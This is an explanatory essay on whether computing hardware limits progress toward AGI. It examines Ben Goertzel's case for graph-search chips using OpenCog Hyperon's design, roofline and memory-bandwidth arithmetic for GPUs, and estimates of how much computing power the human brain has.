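# Is computing infrastructure a barrier to artificial general intelligence? Server farms and AGI-specific chips

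## What does it mean to say that computers hold back AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can, including tasks that nobody built or trained it for. Most AI today runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers. Some researchers hold that this equipment suits one family of AI programs and handicaps the kind that AGI will need. A prominent one is Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who heads SingularityNET, a decentralised network for AI services, and co-founded OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source AGI framework that keeps its knowledge in one large web of linked items. The proposed remedies are large server farms in the short term and, in the medium term, chips that search such webs directly.

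### The argument and its premises

The case starts with software. Goertzel says that deep neural networks, the layered arithmetic models behind most current AI, store enormous numbers of particular patterns but abstract little from them, so they cope badly with situations unlike their training data. He says this in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, a rough, unrevised record of a podcast from the days of the language model GPT-3. But early in 2024 he told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, might make up 20% of an eventual AGI. He expected hybrids that add logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, which creates new programs by mutation and selection.

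Goertzel said in the same interview that such hybrids face practical obstacles because the existing stack of software and hardware "has been very well refined for deep neural networks" and less so for other algorithms.

A poor fit between a program and its hardware matters because it can make a good design look bad. On Goertzel's view, a sound AGI design might already exist but look mediocre because nobody has run it on enough suitable hardware. He points to neural networks, which researchers first tried in the 1940s and which performed poorly until data and computers grew large enough. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 217*, from early 2024, he credits much of their recent success to Nvidia's chips and to software libraries for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Nobody who ran BERT, an early transformer, could easily have foreseen GPT-4. He bets that almost every old idea in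 AI will contribute something once it has suitable hardware, enough data and a place in the right system.

Goertzel also complains about a lack of investment. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that massively parallel, "more lifelike" computers "just haven't been resourced", and that even silicon chips with many independently programmed processors have had little funding. He was discussing simulated chemistry as a route to AGI, and he added that nobody has a good way to estimate in theory how much the lack of this hardware holds such a project back. But he thought the cost of developing unusual chips had already fallen far enough to make an "AGI board", a circuit board that combines several of them, a viable product.

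Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AGI will have to search and rewrite large webs of knowledge as a major part of its work.
2. Common hardware does that work much less efficiently than it does matrix arithmetic.
3. A design of this sort shows its worth only at a scale that the inefficiency puts out of reach.

If all that is right, hardware delays AGI, and more machines or better-suited ones would bring it sooner. The premise about scale looks the weakest. It rests on one precedent, which shows only that a neglected method can turn out to be good, not that this one will. Goertzel himself said he was "hoping" that Hyperon would show similar jumps in ability at greater scale. He also said on The Jim Rutt Show that Hyperon's knowledge store needs its own counterpart to the chain that leads from neural networks through matrix libraries to GPUs. So part of the handicap is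 software that someone still has to write.

He also did not treat the handicap as insurmountable. He told Koetsier that AGI was three to eight years away, and in that conversation he used the term more strictly than usual, to mean a machine with the general intelligence of a really smart human on their best day.

### Processors, memory and the cost of moving data

Whether common hardware does this work badly depends on how a computer spends its time. A processor carries out instructions, and memory holds the program and its data. A cluster is a group of computers joined to work on one job. Its network carries data between machines more slowly than each machine reads its own memory.

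A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every laptop, has a few fast cores that can each follow their own program. This arrangement is called MIMD, for "multiple instruction, multiple data". A GPU is closer to SIMD, "single instruction, multiple data", in which a large group of arithmetic units carries out the same instruction at once, each on its own number. Sharing instructions reduces the control circuitry a chip needs, which leaves more room for arithmetic. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the computer architect Hennessy (2026) compares a core of Intel's Skylake CPU with the second version of Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks that takes SIMD further than a GPU does. Control circuitry, which determines the next step, fills 30% of the CPU core and 2% of the TPU, while circuits that compute fill 21% of the CPU core and 39% of the TPU. But SIMD is less flexible,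 and much of a SIMD machine sits idle when every data item needs a different next step.

FLOP/s measures how many arithmetic operations on decimal numbers such a chip can perform each second, and memory bandwidth measures how many bytes it can read from or write to memory each second. Hennessy lists 2,300 trillion FLOP/s (in a 16-bit format) and 7,370 billion bytes per second for the seventh TPU, or about 312 operations per byte. A program that does less arithmetic than that on each byte it fetches will leave the chip waiting for data. This ratio has risen from about 77 for the second TPU because arithmetic speed has grown 50-fold and memory bandwidth only about 12-fold.

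A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte of data moved. Matrix multiplication has a high arithmetic intensity. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations on three million numbers, including the result. At two bytes per number, that is roughly 333 operations per byte, just enough to keep the newest TPU busy. Following links from one stored item to the next has an arithmetic intensity well below one, because the processor fetches an address, perhaps makes one comparison, and then fetches again.

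Computers separate the processor from memory, following a design that the mathematician John von Neumann described in 1945. The time and energy lost in moving data between the two are called the "von Neumann bottleneck". Hennessy gives the energy used by each operation in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), using figures he credits to the engineer Mark Horowitz. The last column divides each figure by the energy used by a 32-bit addition.

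| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Multiple of a 32-bit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit addition | 0.1 | 1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 37 |
| Control, per instruction, in a fast CPU | 20–40 | 200–400 |
| Read from the nearest cache (small memory on the chip) | 10 | 100 |
| Read from the third-level cache | 100 | 1,000 |
| Read from memory off the chip | 1,300–2,600 | 13,000–26,000 |

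So a fetch from off-chip memory uses as much energy as 13,000 to 26,000 additions, or 350 to 700 floating-point multiplications. These figures are for an older generation of chips, and memory has improved since. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips close to the processor, delivers 15 times the bandwidth of ordinary memory modules for a quarter of the power per access, according to Hennessy. Even at a quarter of the energy, a fetch would use as much as thousands of additions.

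Stacking memory does not reduce latency, the wait for any one item. Latency slows a program that follows a chain of links, because the program cannot request an item until the previous one arrives with its address. A machine can stay busy during these waits by running many searches at once, until it runs out of bandwidth.

The table supports the view that programs which fetch a lot of data and compute little gain little from more FLOP/s. This is not an argument for graph chips in particular, because the makers of neural-network chips face the same energy demands and also put much of their effort into keeping data close to the arithmetic.

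### Graphs, hypergraphs and metagraphs

These programs store knowledge as links between items. In mathematics, a graph consists of nodes (here, the items) and links that each join two nodes. "Ann knows Bob" fits this form, with Ann and Bob as the nodes and one link labeled "knows".

"Ann gave Bob a book" has three participants, so it does not fit in a single link of an ordinary graph, because each link joins only two nodes. A programmer can add a node for the act of giving and link it separately to Ann, Bob and the book. A hypergraph does not need this extra node, because one link can join any number of nodes.

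"Carol doubts that Ann gave Bob a book" needs a still more complex structure, because Carol doubts the whole statement, and that statement is itself a link. In a metagraph, a link can join other links as well as nodes, so the "doubts" link runs from Carol to the "gave" link. In bracket notation, the two sentences are `(gave Ann Bob book)` and `(doubts Carol (gave Ann Bob book))`, the second containing the first.

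Hyperon uses metagraphs, a choice that Alexey Potapov, one of its main developers, explains in Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), *OpenCog Hyperon*. He grants that ordinary graphs can encode a metagraph with extra nodes, like the one for the act of giving. But the software then has to treat those nodes specially whenever it indexes or searches, and the methods that make graph databases fast no longer suit the data. His point is about efficiency, since any of the three structures can represent Carol's doubt and any ordinary computer can store all three.

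The typical job on such a store is pattern matching, which means finding every part of the store that fits a template with blanks, such as "someone gave Bob something". This requires following many links and doing almost no arithmetic, which the energy figures show to be inefficient.

### Three claims in one word

To call computers a "barrier" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

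It can mean that there is too little hardware, a problem that server farms address directly. Researchers can assess this claim by comparing estimates of how much computing a human-level mind needs with what existing machines deliver, or by giving the same program more machines and seeing whether it becomes more capable. The answer also depends on whose hardware is counted. A small AGI project may lack computing power in a world full of data centers because access is too expensive.

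The claim that computers hold back AGI can mean that hardware will stop improving before AGI arrives. Only long-term trends in speed per chip, per dollar and per watt can settle that. Hennessy gives some grounds for worry. The interval between chip generations is growing, and the computing that AI developers want rises about fourfold a year, roughly twice the rate at which GPUs improve. Demand that grows faster than chips improve leads to higher bills, but it does not show whether that improvement is near its end. Goertzel's argument does not depend on hardware progress ending. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said he expected a wave of new specialised chips within three to five years.

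It can also mean that the hardware is of the wrong kind, which is Goertzel's central claim. Someone could test half of this claim by running the same graph program on a CPU, a GPU and a specialised chip and comparing the results for equal money or equal energy. The other half is that AGI needs that program, which no chip benchmark can show. A chip that matched patterns a thousand times faster would bring AGI closer only if slow pattern matching were holding it back.

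The three may not occur together. FLOP/s could be abundant and still growing while a graph program left most of them unused. Moving that program to a bigger server farm would speed it up somewhat, but each machine would still suit it poorly, and the network would add delays.

The different meanings of this claim are easy to confuse, as an exchange on The Jim Rutt Show illustrates. Rutt, the host, suggested that the "real barrier" to simulating a whole brain was the lack of suitably parallel hardware. Goertzel agreed that simulating a hundred billion realistic neurons at a reasonable cost would probably have to wait for better machines. He did not mind the wait, because he saw at least several years of research to do before scale became the main problem. For that route to AGI, at least, hardware was not the most immediate obstacle, since he had said earlier in the conversation that instruments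 cannot yet record enough of the brain's activity to reveal how it forms abstractions.

### A quarrel between specialisations

The dispute is between kinds of specialised chip, because the GPU is already one. Engineers designed it to draw video games, and neural-network researchers adopted it because it was very good at matrix arithmetic. Goertzel thinks it may come to be seen as the first in a series of chips that each sped up a particular AI method. Graphcore already sells a chip for graphs, he notes, but it does floating-point arithmetic on them, and he wants one that does discrete operations, such as checking whether two symbols match.

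Another critic of the GPU, Overmann (2026), proposes in *Creating Intelligence* an AGI design that represents information as sets and retrieves it by finding stored sets that match part of a query. He defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any new skill quickly, whatever the learner already knows. His method works on single bits and involves no floating-point matrices, so he concludes that it "would not benefit from contemporary graphics or tensor processing hardware" and that, to scale well, computation should happen inside the memory. He hopes to reduce energy use, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and the clusters behind large language models draw megawatts. He has published working code for the core method, but the hardware is, in his word, "hypothetical". Whether GPUs are wrong for AGI on these grounds depends on whether AGI will resemble his design.

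Developers can also design software to suit the hardware, as Goertzel did in his own projects. Webmind, his system of the late 1990s, consisted of many semi-independent agents. Its successor, Novamente, instead ran a set of reasoning processes over one shared store of knowledge. Goertzel and colleagues explain that the first design would suit a machine with a vast number of independent processors, while the second is more promising on conventional computers. They suggest that a design in between might suit a chip with processors inside its memory.

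Their example of the first sort of machine, Danny Hillis's Connection Machine, is a poor one. They describe it as having up to 128,000 fully independent processors, but the early models had at most 65,536 very simple ones that all executed the same instruction, and the later CM-5, whose processors were independent, had far fewer. The error does not affect the main point, that hardware pushed the group from one AGI design to another. That change is fair evidence that hardware shapes this research, but weaker evidence that hardware stops it, since the group found a design that ran.

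GPUs can also do some graph work well. The OpenCog design paper *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (2020) acknowledges that several GPUs together can match patterns efficiently on an unchanging knowledge store if the search is breadth-first, covering all the neighbours at one distance before moving further out. Such a search suits GPUs because it involves many similar steps that can run at once. On The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel described his proposed pattern-matching chip as suited to much the same case, in which many searches run over a graph that doesn't change. If the graph keeps changing, moving data around the chip becomes inefficient. The proposed chip therefore has to outperform GPUs on stable graphs, where its own proponents consider them efficient, and it would lose some of its advantage on fast-changing ones.

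## Why would some AGI designs run badly on today's processors?

OpenCog Hyperon is a good test case because its developers have described in detail how it stores knowledge and runs programs. It stores its knowledge and programs in one structure, and mostly works by searching that structure and adding to it.

### How Hyperon works

The structure is the Atomspace, a metagraph whose nodes and links the developers call "atoms". Programmers write for it in MeTTa, a language the team designed for it. Goertzel and colleagues describe four kinds of atom. A symbol is a name, such as `Plato`. A variable is a blank written with a dollar sign, such as `$x`. An expression is a list of other atoms in brackets. A grounded atom stands for something outside the metagraph, such as a decimal number, a piece of Python code or a whole neural network.

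A MeTTa program is itself a set of expressions in the Atomspace, and running it means finding expressions that fit a pattern and producing new ones. These two rules define addition, with `Z` for zero and `S` for "one more than":

- `(= (add (S $x) $y) (add $x (S $y)))`
- `(= (add Z $x) $x)`

To add one and one in MeTTa, a programmer enters `(add (S Z) (S Z))`. The interpreter searches the Atomspace for an equation whose left side matches, and rewrites the request as `(add Z (S (S Z)))`. It searches again and gets `(S (S Z))`, which is two. A third search finds no equation that applies, so it stops. An ordinary processor adds one and one in a single instruction. MeTTa programs can avoid the slow method for arithmetic by using a grounded atom to call ordinary code, but rules of reasoning that the system should be able to inspect and change have to run this way.

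That ability is the reason for the design. The rules are in the same store as the facts, so a query can retrieve them, and MeTTa has functions for adding and removing atoms. Potapov considered writing Hyperon as a Python library but decided against it because the system could not reason about rules that existed only as Python code.

Several methods of reasoning and learning work together on the Atomspace. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions from stored statements. Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) spreads importance values between linked atoms. Evolutionary learning breeds new program fragments, and pattern mining looks for regularities. As an example of how the methods combine, Goertzel said on The Jim Rutt Show that PLN picks two statements ECAN has marked as important and derives another from them. He compared this to evolution, with importance as fitness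 and the two statements as parents.

Goertzel calls this cooperation "cognitive synergy". A method that gets stuck can pass its half-finished work to another, which is easier if both keep that work in the same store. On The Jim Rutt Show, he contrasted this with a chatbot that sends a question to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha and receives an answer, with neither program having access to the other's intermediate steps. The drawback of a shared store is that many processes read and change one large structure in an order that is hard to predict.

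### One query, fetch by fetch

An example from Goertzel and colleagues shows what such a search requires of a processor. The Atomspace contains a fact, `(Fact (Human Plato))`, and a rule, `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`. The query asks for anything that fits both `(Implies $a $b)` and `(Fact $a)`, with the same value for `$a` in each, and tells the interpreter to output `(Inferred $b)`. In a simple implementation, the search might go like this:

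1. The processor looks up `Implies` in an index and reads the address of the rule.
2. It fetches the rule, which contains the addresses of its two parts.
3. It fetches those parts. `(Human $x)` becomes the value of `$a`, and `(Mortal $x)` becomes the value of `$b`.
4. The rest of the query now reads `(Fact (Human $x))`, so the processor looks up facts about humans in the index and reads an address.
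5. It fetches the fact at that address and finds that it fits if `$x` is `Plato`.
6. It puts `Plato` into `$b` and outputs `(Inferred (Mortal Plato))`.

If a query doesn't mention humans but the rule needed to answer it does, the processor must read the rule before it can look up facts about humans. Ordinary memory takes about 100 nanoseconds to deliver an item, which is 400 clock cycles for a processor core running at 4 GHz. Five fetches in a row take 2,000 cycles, for only a handful of comparisons. A store of two lines would fit in the nearest cache and avoid most of this wait, but a store of a billion atoms would not. The details depend on how the software lays out its data. Hyperon's default version, for instance, keeps atoms in a forest of trees rather than as separate objects.

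MeTTa's matching is also more demanding than an ordinary database lookup, because both the query and the stored expressions can contain blanks. The software has to find values for all the blanks that make the two expressions identical, which logicians call unification. For example, `(A ($a $a) A)` matches `($b (B B) $b)`, with `B` for `$a` and `A` for `$b`. It does not match `($b (B $b) $b)`, because `$b` would have to be `A`, so `$a` would have to be both `B` and `A`. Potapov says that none of the existing query engines supported this, which is one reason the team built its own store.

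Large queries contain many such searches. Adam Vandervorst, another Hyperon developer, gives the example of a query that finds every message some process has sent and, for each message, runs another query to find the process waiting to receive it. Unless a compiler optimises this, a thousand messages lead to a thousand further searches. These searches don't depend on each other, so a parallel machine can run them at the same time, although each one still has to fetch its own items in order. A GPU handles many short chains of fetches much better than a single long chain.

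### The roofline model

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to work out the highest speed that a program could reach on a given chip:

**attainable speed = min(peak speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)**

A program's speed is limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic or how fast memory can deliver data, whichever is lower. The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, in which attainable speed rises in a straight slope as arithmetic intensity increases, then goes flat.

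Nvidia's B200, a GPU widely used in data centers, has a published peak of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of about 8 trillion bytes per second. To reach that peak, a program must perform about 281 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, close to the 312 for Google's seventh-generation TPU.

Multiplying two n×n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 2n³ operations on 6n² bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is n/3. The intensity rises with n because the chip uses each number n times, as long as it keeps blocks of the matrices in its cache while it works on them. The B200 can in principle run at full speed when n is about 844 or more.

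A graph search does not reuse data in this way. If it reads an eight-byte address and makes one comparison, it does an eighth of an operation per byte. It may do worse, because a GPU fetches at least 32 bytes at a time and the search may not need the other 24.

| Program on a B200 | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillions per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4,096×4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 2,250 | all |
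| Multiplying 300×300 matrices | 100 | 800 | about a third |
| Language model writing for one user | 1 | 8 | 1/281 |
| Graph search, every fetched byte useful | 0.125 | 1 | 1/2,250 |
| Graph search, 8 of every 32 bytes useful | 0.031 | 0.25 | 1/9,000 |

A scattered graph search may thus use about a ten-thousandth of the chip's peak speed. That peak is for multiplying and adding decimal numbers in matrices, which the search does not do at all. The fraction therefore mainly shows how much of an expensive chip sits idle, and another machine would not necessarily run the search ten thousand times faster.

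A server CPU that has a memory bandwidth of 600 billion bytes per second and fetches 64 bytes at a time can follow at most about 9 billion links per second through a graph too large for its caches. The limit for the B200 GPU is 250 billion, even though this task uses the GPU poorly.

The GPU can approach that limit only if the graph fits in its own memory and a great many searches run at once. A B200 has about 180 billion bytes of memory, enough for a billion atoms at 100 bytes each. But Potapov wants metagraphs to contain at least as much information as language models digest in training, which would take far more memory. If the GPU's memory takes half a microsecond to deliver an item, the GPU must have about 125,000 requests under way at once to use all its bandwidth. With only a single chain of links to follow, it would manage about 2 million links per second, compared with about 10 million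 for the CPU.

### Caches, wasted bytes and idle threads

Irregular programs often fall well short of the upper limit set by the roofline model, partly because caches help them less. Caches speed up most programs because they tend to reuse recent data and to use items stored next to each other in memory. After one fetch, the next several items are often already on the chip.

André Senna, who leads the design of a version of the Atomspace that runs on several machines, says in Goertzel and colleagues that searches of an Atomspace follow neither tendency, so the caching rules in standard database software perform badly on it. He was writing about databases, but a processor's caches rely on the same two tendencies. His solution is to have Hyperon select what to cache, using patterns that describe the part of the graph it is working on. Programmers can do this in software when choosing between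 a machine's own memory and a distant server, but they have much less control over what a CPU keeps in its cache.

A GPU runs its threads (separate sequences of instructions) in groups called warps, usually of 32, and the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. *Hardware Acceleration for Knowledge Graph Processing* (Besta, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works well when the threads in a warp read neighbouring items, because the GPU can then combine their requests. If the threads need different instructions, the warp "diverges" and some threads wait while others work.

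Uneven graphs make this worse. Suppose each thread in a warp examines the neighbours of one node, and 31 of the nodes have three neighbours while one has a thousand. The whole warp stays occupied until the thousandth neighbour has been examined, which wastes about 97% of its capacity. Good graph software avoids most of this waste by dividing a node with many neighbours among many threads, though planning the division takes some extra work.

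Besta and colleagues describe a typical compromise in DGL-KE, a program that trains numerical representations of the items in a knowledge graph. DGL-KE samples the graph at random on the CPU, because GPUs handle random memory access inefficiently, and sends the results to the GPU for the arithmetic. Their review also cites a large body of work on running graph databases and queries on GPUs, so programmers have ways to reduce the mismatch between graph workloads and GPUs.

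Hyperon's developers expect better software to make it much faster. They are building a new engine called MORK. According to its project page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, redesigning certain bottlenecks could speed up important uses "by thousands to millions of times". MORK is meant to run on ordinary CPUs and to store expressions compactly, so that each fetch brings in more useful data. The developers aim to search and transform more than a billion atoms on a single high-end workstation, and to make full use of a machine with 128 cores. They list support for specialised accelerators only as a possible later direction.

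These figures are hopes, not measurements. But if even the low end of that range is right, inefficient software has reduced Hyperon's performance by about as much as anyone could hope a new chip would improve it. Poor results from earlier versions would then be weak evidence about the limits of CPUs.

### Language models run into the same limit

Memory bandwidth also limits language models when they serve one user. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must read all the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 billion bytes, which a B200 can read only 57 times per second. The chip therefore can't generate more than 57 tokens per second for one user this way, however fast its arithmetic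 is.

The remedy is to serve many users together. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token, which raises the arithmetic intensity to about 100 operations per byte for 100 users. With about 280 users, the chip could multiply by the weights at full speed. The gain is smaller in practice because the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation, which users can't share.

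Grouping graph searches together helps much less, because two searches of a large graph will seldom need the same atom at the same moment, whereas every user of an ordinary language model needs every weight. Running many searches at once keeps the memory busy, but each fetched byte still usually serves only one search. The exceptions are searches that sweep through the same region of a stable graph, which are also the ones that suit GPUs.

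### Do transformers multiply more than they need to?

Goertzel also criticises the way GPUs run neural networks. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that a transformer on Nvidia hardware does unnecessary parallel work because it is "multiplying parts of the matrix that don't need to change". He thought Rholang, a programming language for parallel processes, could make transformers inside Hyperon more efficient, but he added "if it's true" and gave no measurements. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), he also complained that transformers repeatedly store slightly different copies of the same thing. He concluded that a system that abstracted its knowledge better could do as much with less energy.

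Research on sparse computation, which skips calculations that contribute little or nothing, supports part of this. Many large language models are now "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their weights into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. One is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B, which *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes as faster than other models of its size. As its name indicates, it has 120 billion weights and activates 12 billion for each token. Around nine-tenths of the multiplications in a model of that size were evidently avoidable.

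But mixtures of experts achieve this saving on GPUs, because they skip whole blocks and leave the remaining arithmetic dense. Skipping scattered numbers is much harder to turn into a speedup, because the chip has to look up which numbers to use and fetch them from irregular places. Suppose only one multiplication in ten is necessary. Skipping the other nine saves time only if the chip still runs at more than a tenth of full speed. If irregular access slows it to a hundredth of full speed, skipping them takes ten times as long as doing all ten multiplications at full speed.

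For this reason, engineers sometimes deliberately add unnecessary arithmetic. TC-GNN, another program in the review by Besta and colleagues, converts sparse graph data into dense blocks so that a GPU's matrix units can process it. Goertzel is right that transformers on GPUs do unnecessary multiplications, but much of that waste makes regular memory access possible. A rival design would have to save more by skipping those multiplications than it lost through irregular memory access.

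Sparsity does make mixtures of experts somewhat harder to run efficiently. Each block of weights processes only some of the tokens, so a server needs perhaps ten times as many users to reuse Nemotron's weights as often as those of a model that activates all of them. Sparser language models therefore need more memory bandwidth for each operation, as graph programs do.

### Does AGI need a graph?

Hyperon therefore runs inefficiently on common hardware. This holds back AGI only if AGI has to work somewhat like Hyperon, and Goertzel has two main reasons for thinking it does.

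One is abstraction. By AGI he means software that can achieve complex goals that differ in kind from its training data and programming. He argues that this takes concise general ideas, because a simple model that accounts for many observations is more likely to hold for new ones. He finds little abstraction in neural networks. On The Jim Rutt Show he gave the example of a language model that had to get a large table through a small door and suggested using a table saw. A table saw is a bench with a built-in blade, not a saw for cutting tables, and the model's training data presumably included enough about carpentry to work that out. He considers the Atomspace better suited to abstraction because it can represent patterns at many levels, from a single pixel to a general law.

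His other reason is multistep reasoning, in which errors accumulate. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 20 steps has a 36% chance. PLN gives each statement a probability and a level of confidence that the evidence justifies, so the system can detect when a chain has become too weak to rely on. Goertzel suggested on The Jim Rutt Show that a transformer trained to keep track of both might reason better. His argument was partly about expense, since he expected language models to go "a lot further" at multistep reasoning, but at a worsening ratio of cost to benefit.

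Potapov adds that the parts of an AGI need a shared picture of the situation. Suppose someone asks a language model to play on two chessboards at once and to move the same type of piece on both. He argues in Goertzel and colleagues that the model could call a chess program for each board but could not coordinate them, because it would have no information about the positions or the programs' reasoning. He allows that a huge neural network trained on all available data might learn such a shared picture by itself, but in 2023 he thought this would take far more computing power than was available.

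These arguments were more persuasive in 2023, when Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* traced many of the weaknesses of language models to parts missing from their basic design. The usual reply is that neural networks can learn abstraction and reasoning without an explicit graph. Language is a precedent. In *Let's give the symbolists their due*, a critic of Goertzel on an AGI mailing list recalls that OpenCog developers spent a decade trying to learn a formal grammar from text, only for language models, which never settle on one, to overtake them.

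Later results favour the critic. ARC-AGI-3 tests abstraction by having an AI system explore unfamiliar environments, work out the goal without instructions and plan how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The difference supports Goertzel's view that memory matters, but the model reached the higher score without an Atomspace.

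Goertzel and his colleagues gave "groundbreaking mathematical theorems" as an example of multistep reasoning that would be hard for language models. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Errors need not accumulate if a program checks each step. Proof checkers are symbolic software, which is a point in favour of combining such software with language models, but they run on ordinary CPUs.

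Some of the best evidence that neural networks still need symbolic help comes from a Tufts University paper, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The paper tested neural models that control robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings from peg to peg. The models solved small versions but failed as the number of rings grew. The researchers favour a hybrid in which a neural network recognises patterns and a symbolic program does the planning. That supports Goertzel's preference for hybrids, but a laptop can plan a Tower of Hanoi solution with a few lines of code, so the result doesn't by itself show a need for an enormous metagraph or a chip to search one.

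Goertzel still holds this view. In his 2026 essay on OpenBGI, his new organisation for developing AGI, he argues that ten times the training compute now brings only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and not the kind of generalisation that AGI requires. He lists what AGI needs, including lasting memory, reasoning that can inspect its own steps, and a system for running programs across many machines that is designed for AGI "from the ground up" rather than inherited from matrix multiplication. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) likewise suggests that Hyperon and similar designs may prove valuable as scaling brings diminishing returns. But lower returns from one method do not show that another will do better, and most items on Goertzel's list are capabilities that may not require a graph.

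Goertzel's own latest system, OmegaClaw, relies heavily on language models. It is a framework for AI agents that remember past conversations and can modify their own code. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he describes its first agent as ordinary language models with "a thin but real" layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning on top, and says it is definitely not human-level AGI yet. He plans to give Hyperon a larger role.

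How much the wrong hardware slows a hybrid of this kind depends on how much of its running time it spends searching the graph. Even an infinitely fast graph chip would make the whole system only 1.1 times as fast if searching takes 10% of the running time, but could make it ten times as fast if searching takes 90%. An earlier attempt by Goertzel's group to connect a neural-network library to OpenCog suggests that the share can be large, since OpenCog was considerably slower than the neural-network software, especially when that software ran on GPUs. But that was before the redesign of OpenCog, which MORK's developers hope will make it thousands of times faster.

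## Do existing machines already have enough computing power?

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power AGI needs because there is no agreed example to measure, so researchers start from the human brain. By most of their estimates, one modern GPU can do as much arithmetic as a brain. But a brain also sends signals across hundreds of trillions of connections, and by that measure a cluster of thousands of GPUs is only roughly equal to one brain.

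### Counting the brain's arithmetic

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his well-known 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers could already imitate much of what it does. The retina sends the brain about a million signals reporting edges and movement, roughly ten times per second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 100 trillion. The last step is the weak one because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina.

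Scaling up from a part that engineers understand is one of four methods in the most thorough study of the question, Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Another method counts signals. A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith multiplied three ranges:

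**10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations per spike at each synapse = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

That is 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion FLOP/s. A third method compares the brain's energy use with the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. The fourth starts from how much information the brain moves around. Weighing all four, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software.

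The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he puts the number of synapses at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and allows one operation per spike. He also thinks that simulating neurons takes more computing power than doing the same work directly. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also cites a programmer who needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a 1990 Super Nintendo console perfectly, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz and 25-megahertz PCs could imitate it well enough to play the games.

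Byrnes would cut the estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 on these grounds, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. Even without the cut, he considers 100 trillion FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's gaming graphics card, the RTX 4090, reaches 83 trillion FLOP/s. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run AGI at human speed. He sets a high standard for AGI, requiring a machine that can invent new science as well as John von Neumann did, but he allows engineers about three years to make the software efficient after they learn how to build AGI.

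Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI to need far more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, their median estimate was that AGI would still need 300,000 trillion FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, even by a lower standard of AGI. Byrnes guesses they were imagining a much larger language model with no important new ideas.

A B200 GPU's peak speed (2,250 trillion FLOP/s) is twice Carlsmith's central figure and 22 times Byrnes's limit. Reaching the top of Carlsmith's range would take 44 of these GPUs, and reaching the Metaculus median would take about 130. A large cluster has thousands of GPUs, far more than any of these estimates requires.

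### How much does a brain store?

A processor can't make full use of its arithmetic speed if data reaches it too slowly, so Byrnes also estimates how much information the brain stores. He supposes that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits per second for 25 years gives about the same total. The RTX 4090 could read this much data 100 times per second.

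In 2024 Byrnes raised this estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He didn't change his odds for the gaming PC, although 100 gigabytes is about four times its graphics card's memory. A B200 could hold that much in memory and read all of it about 80 times per second.

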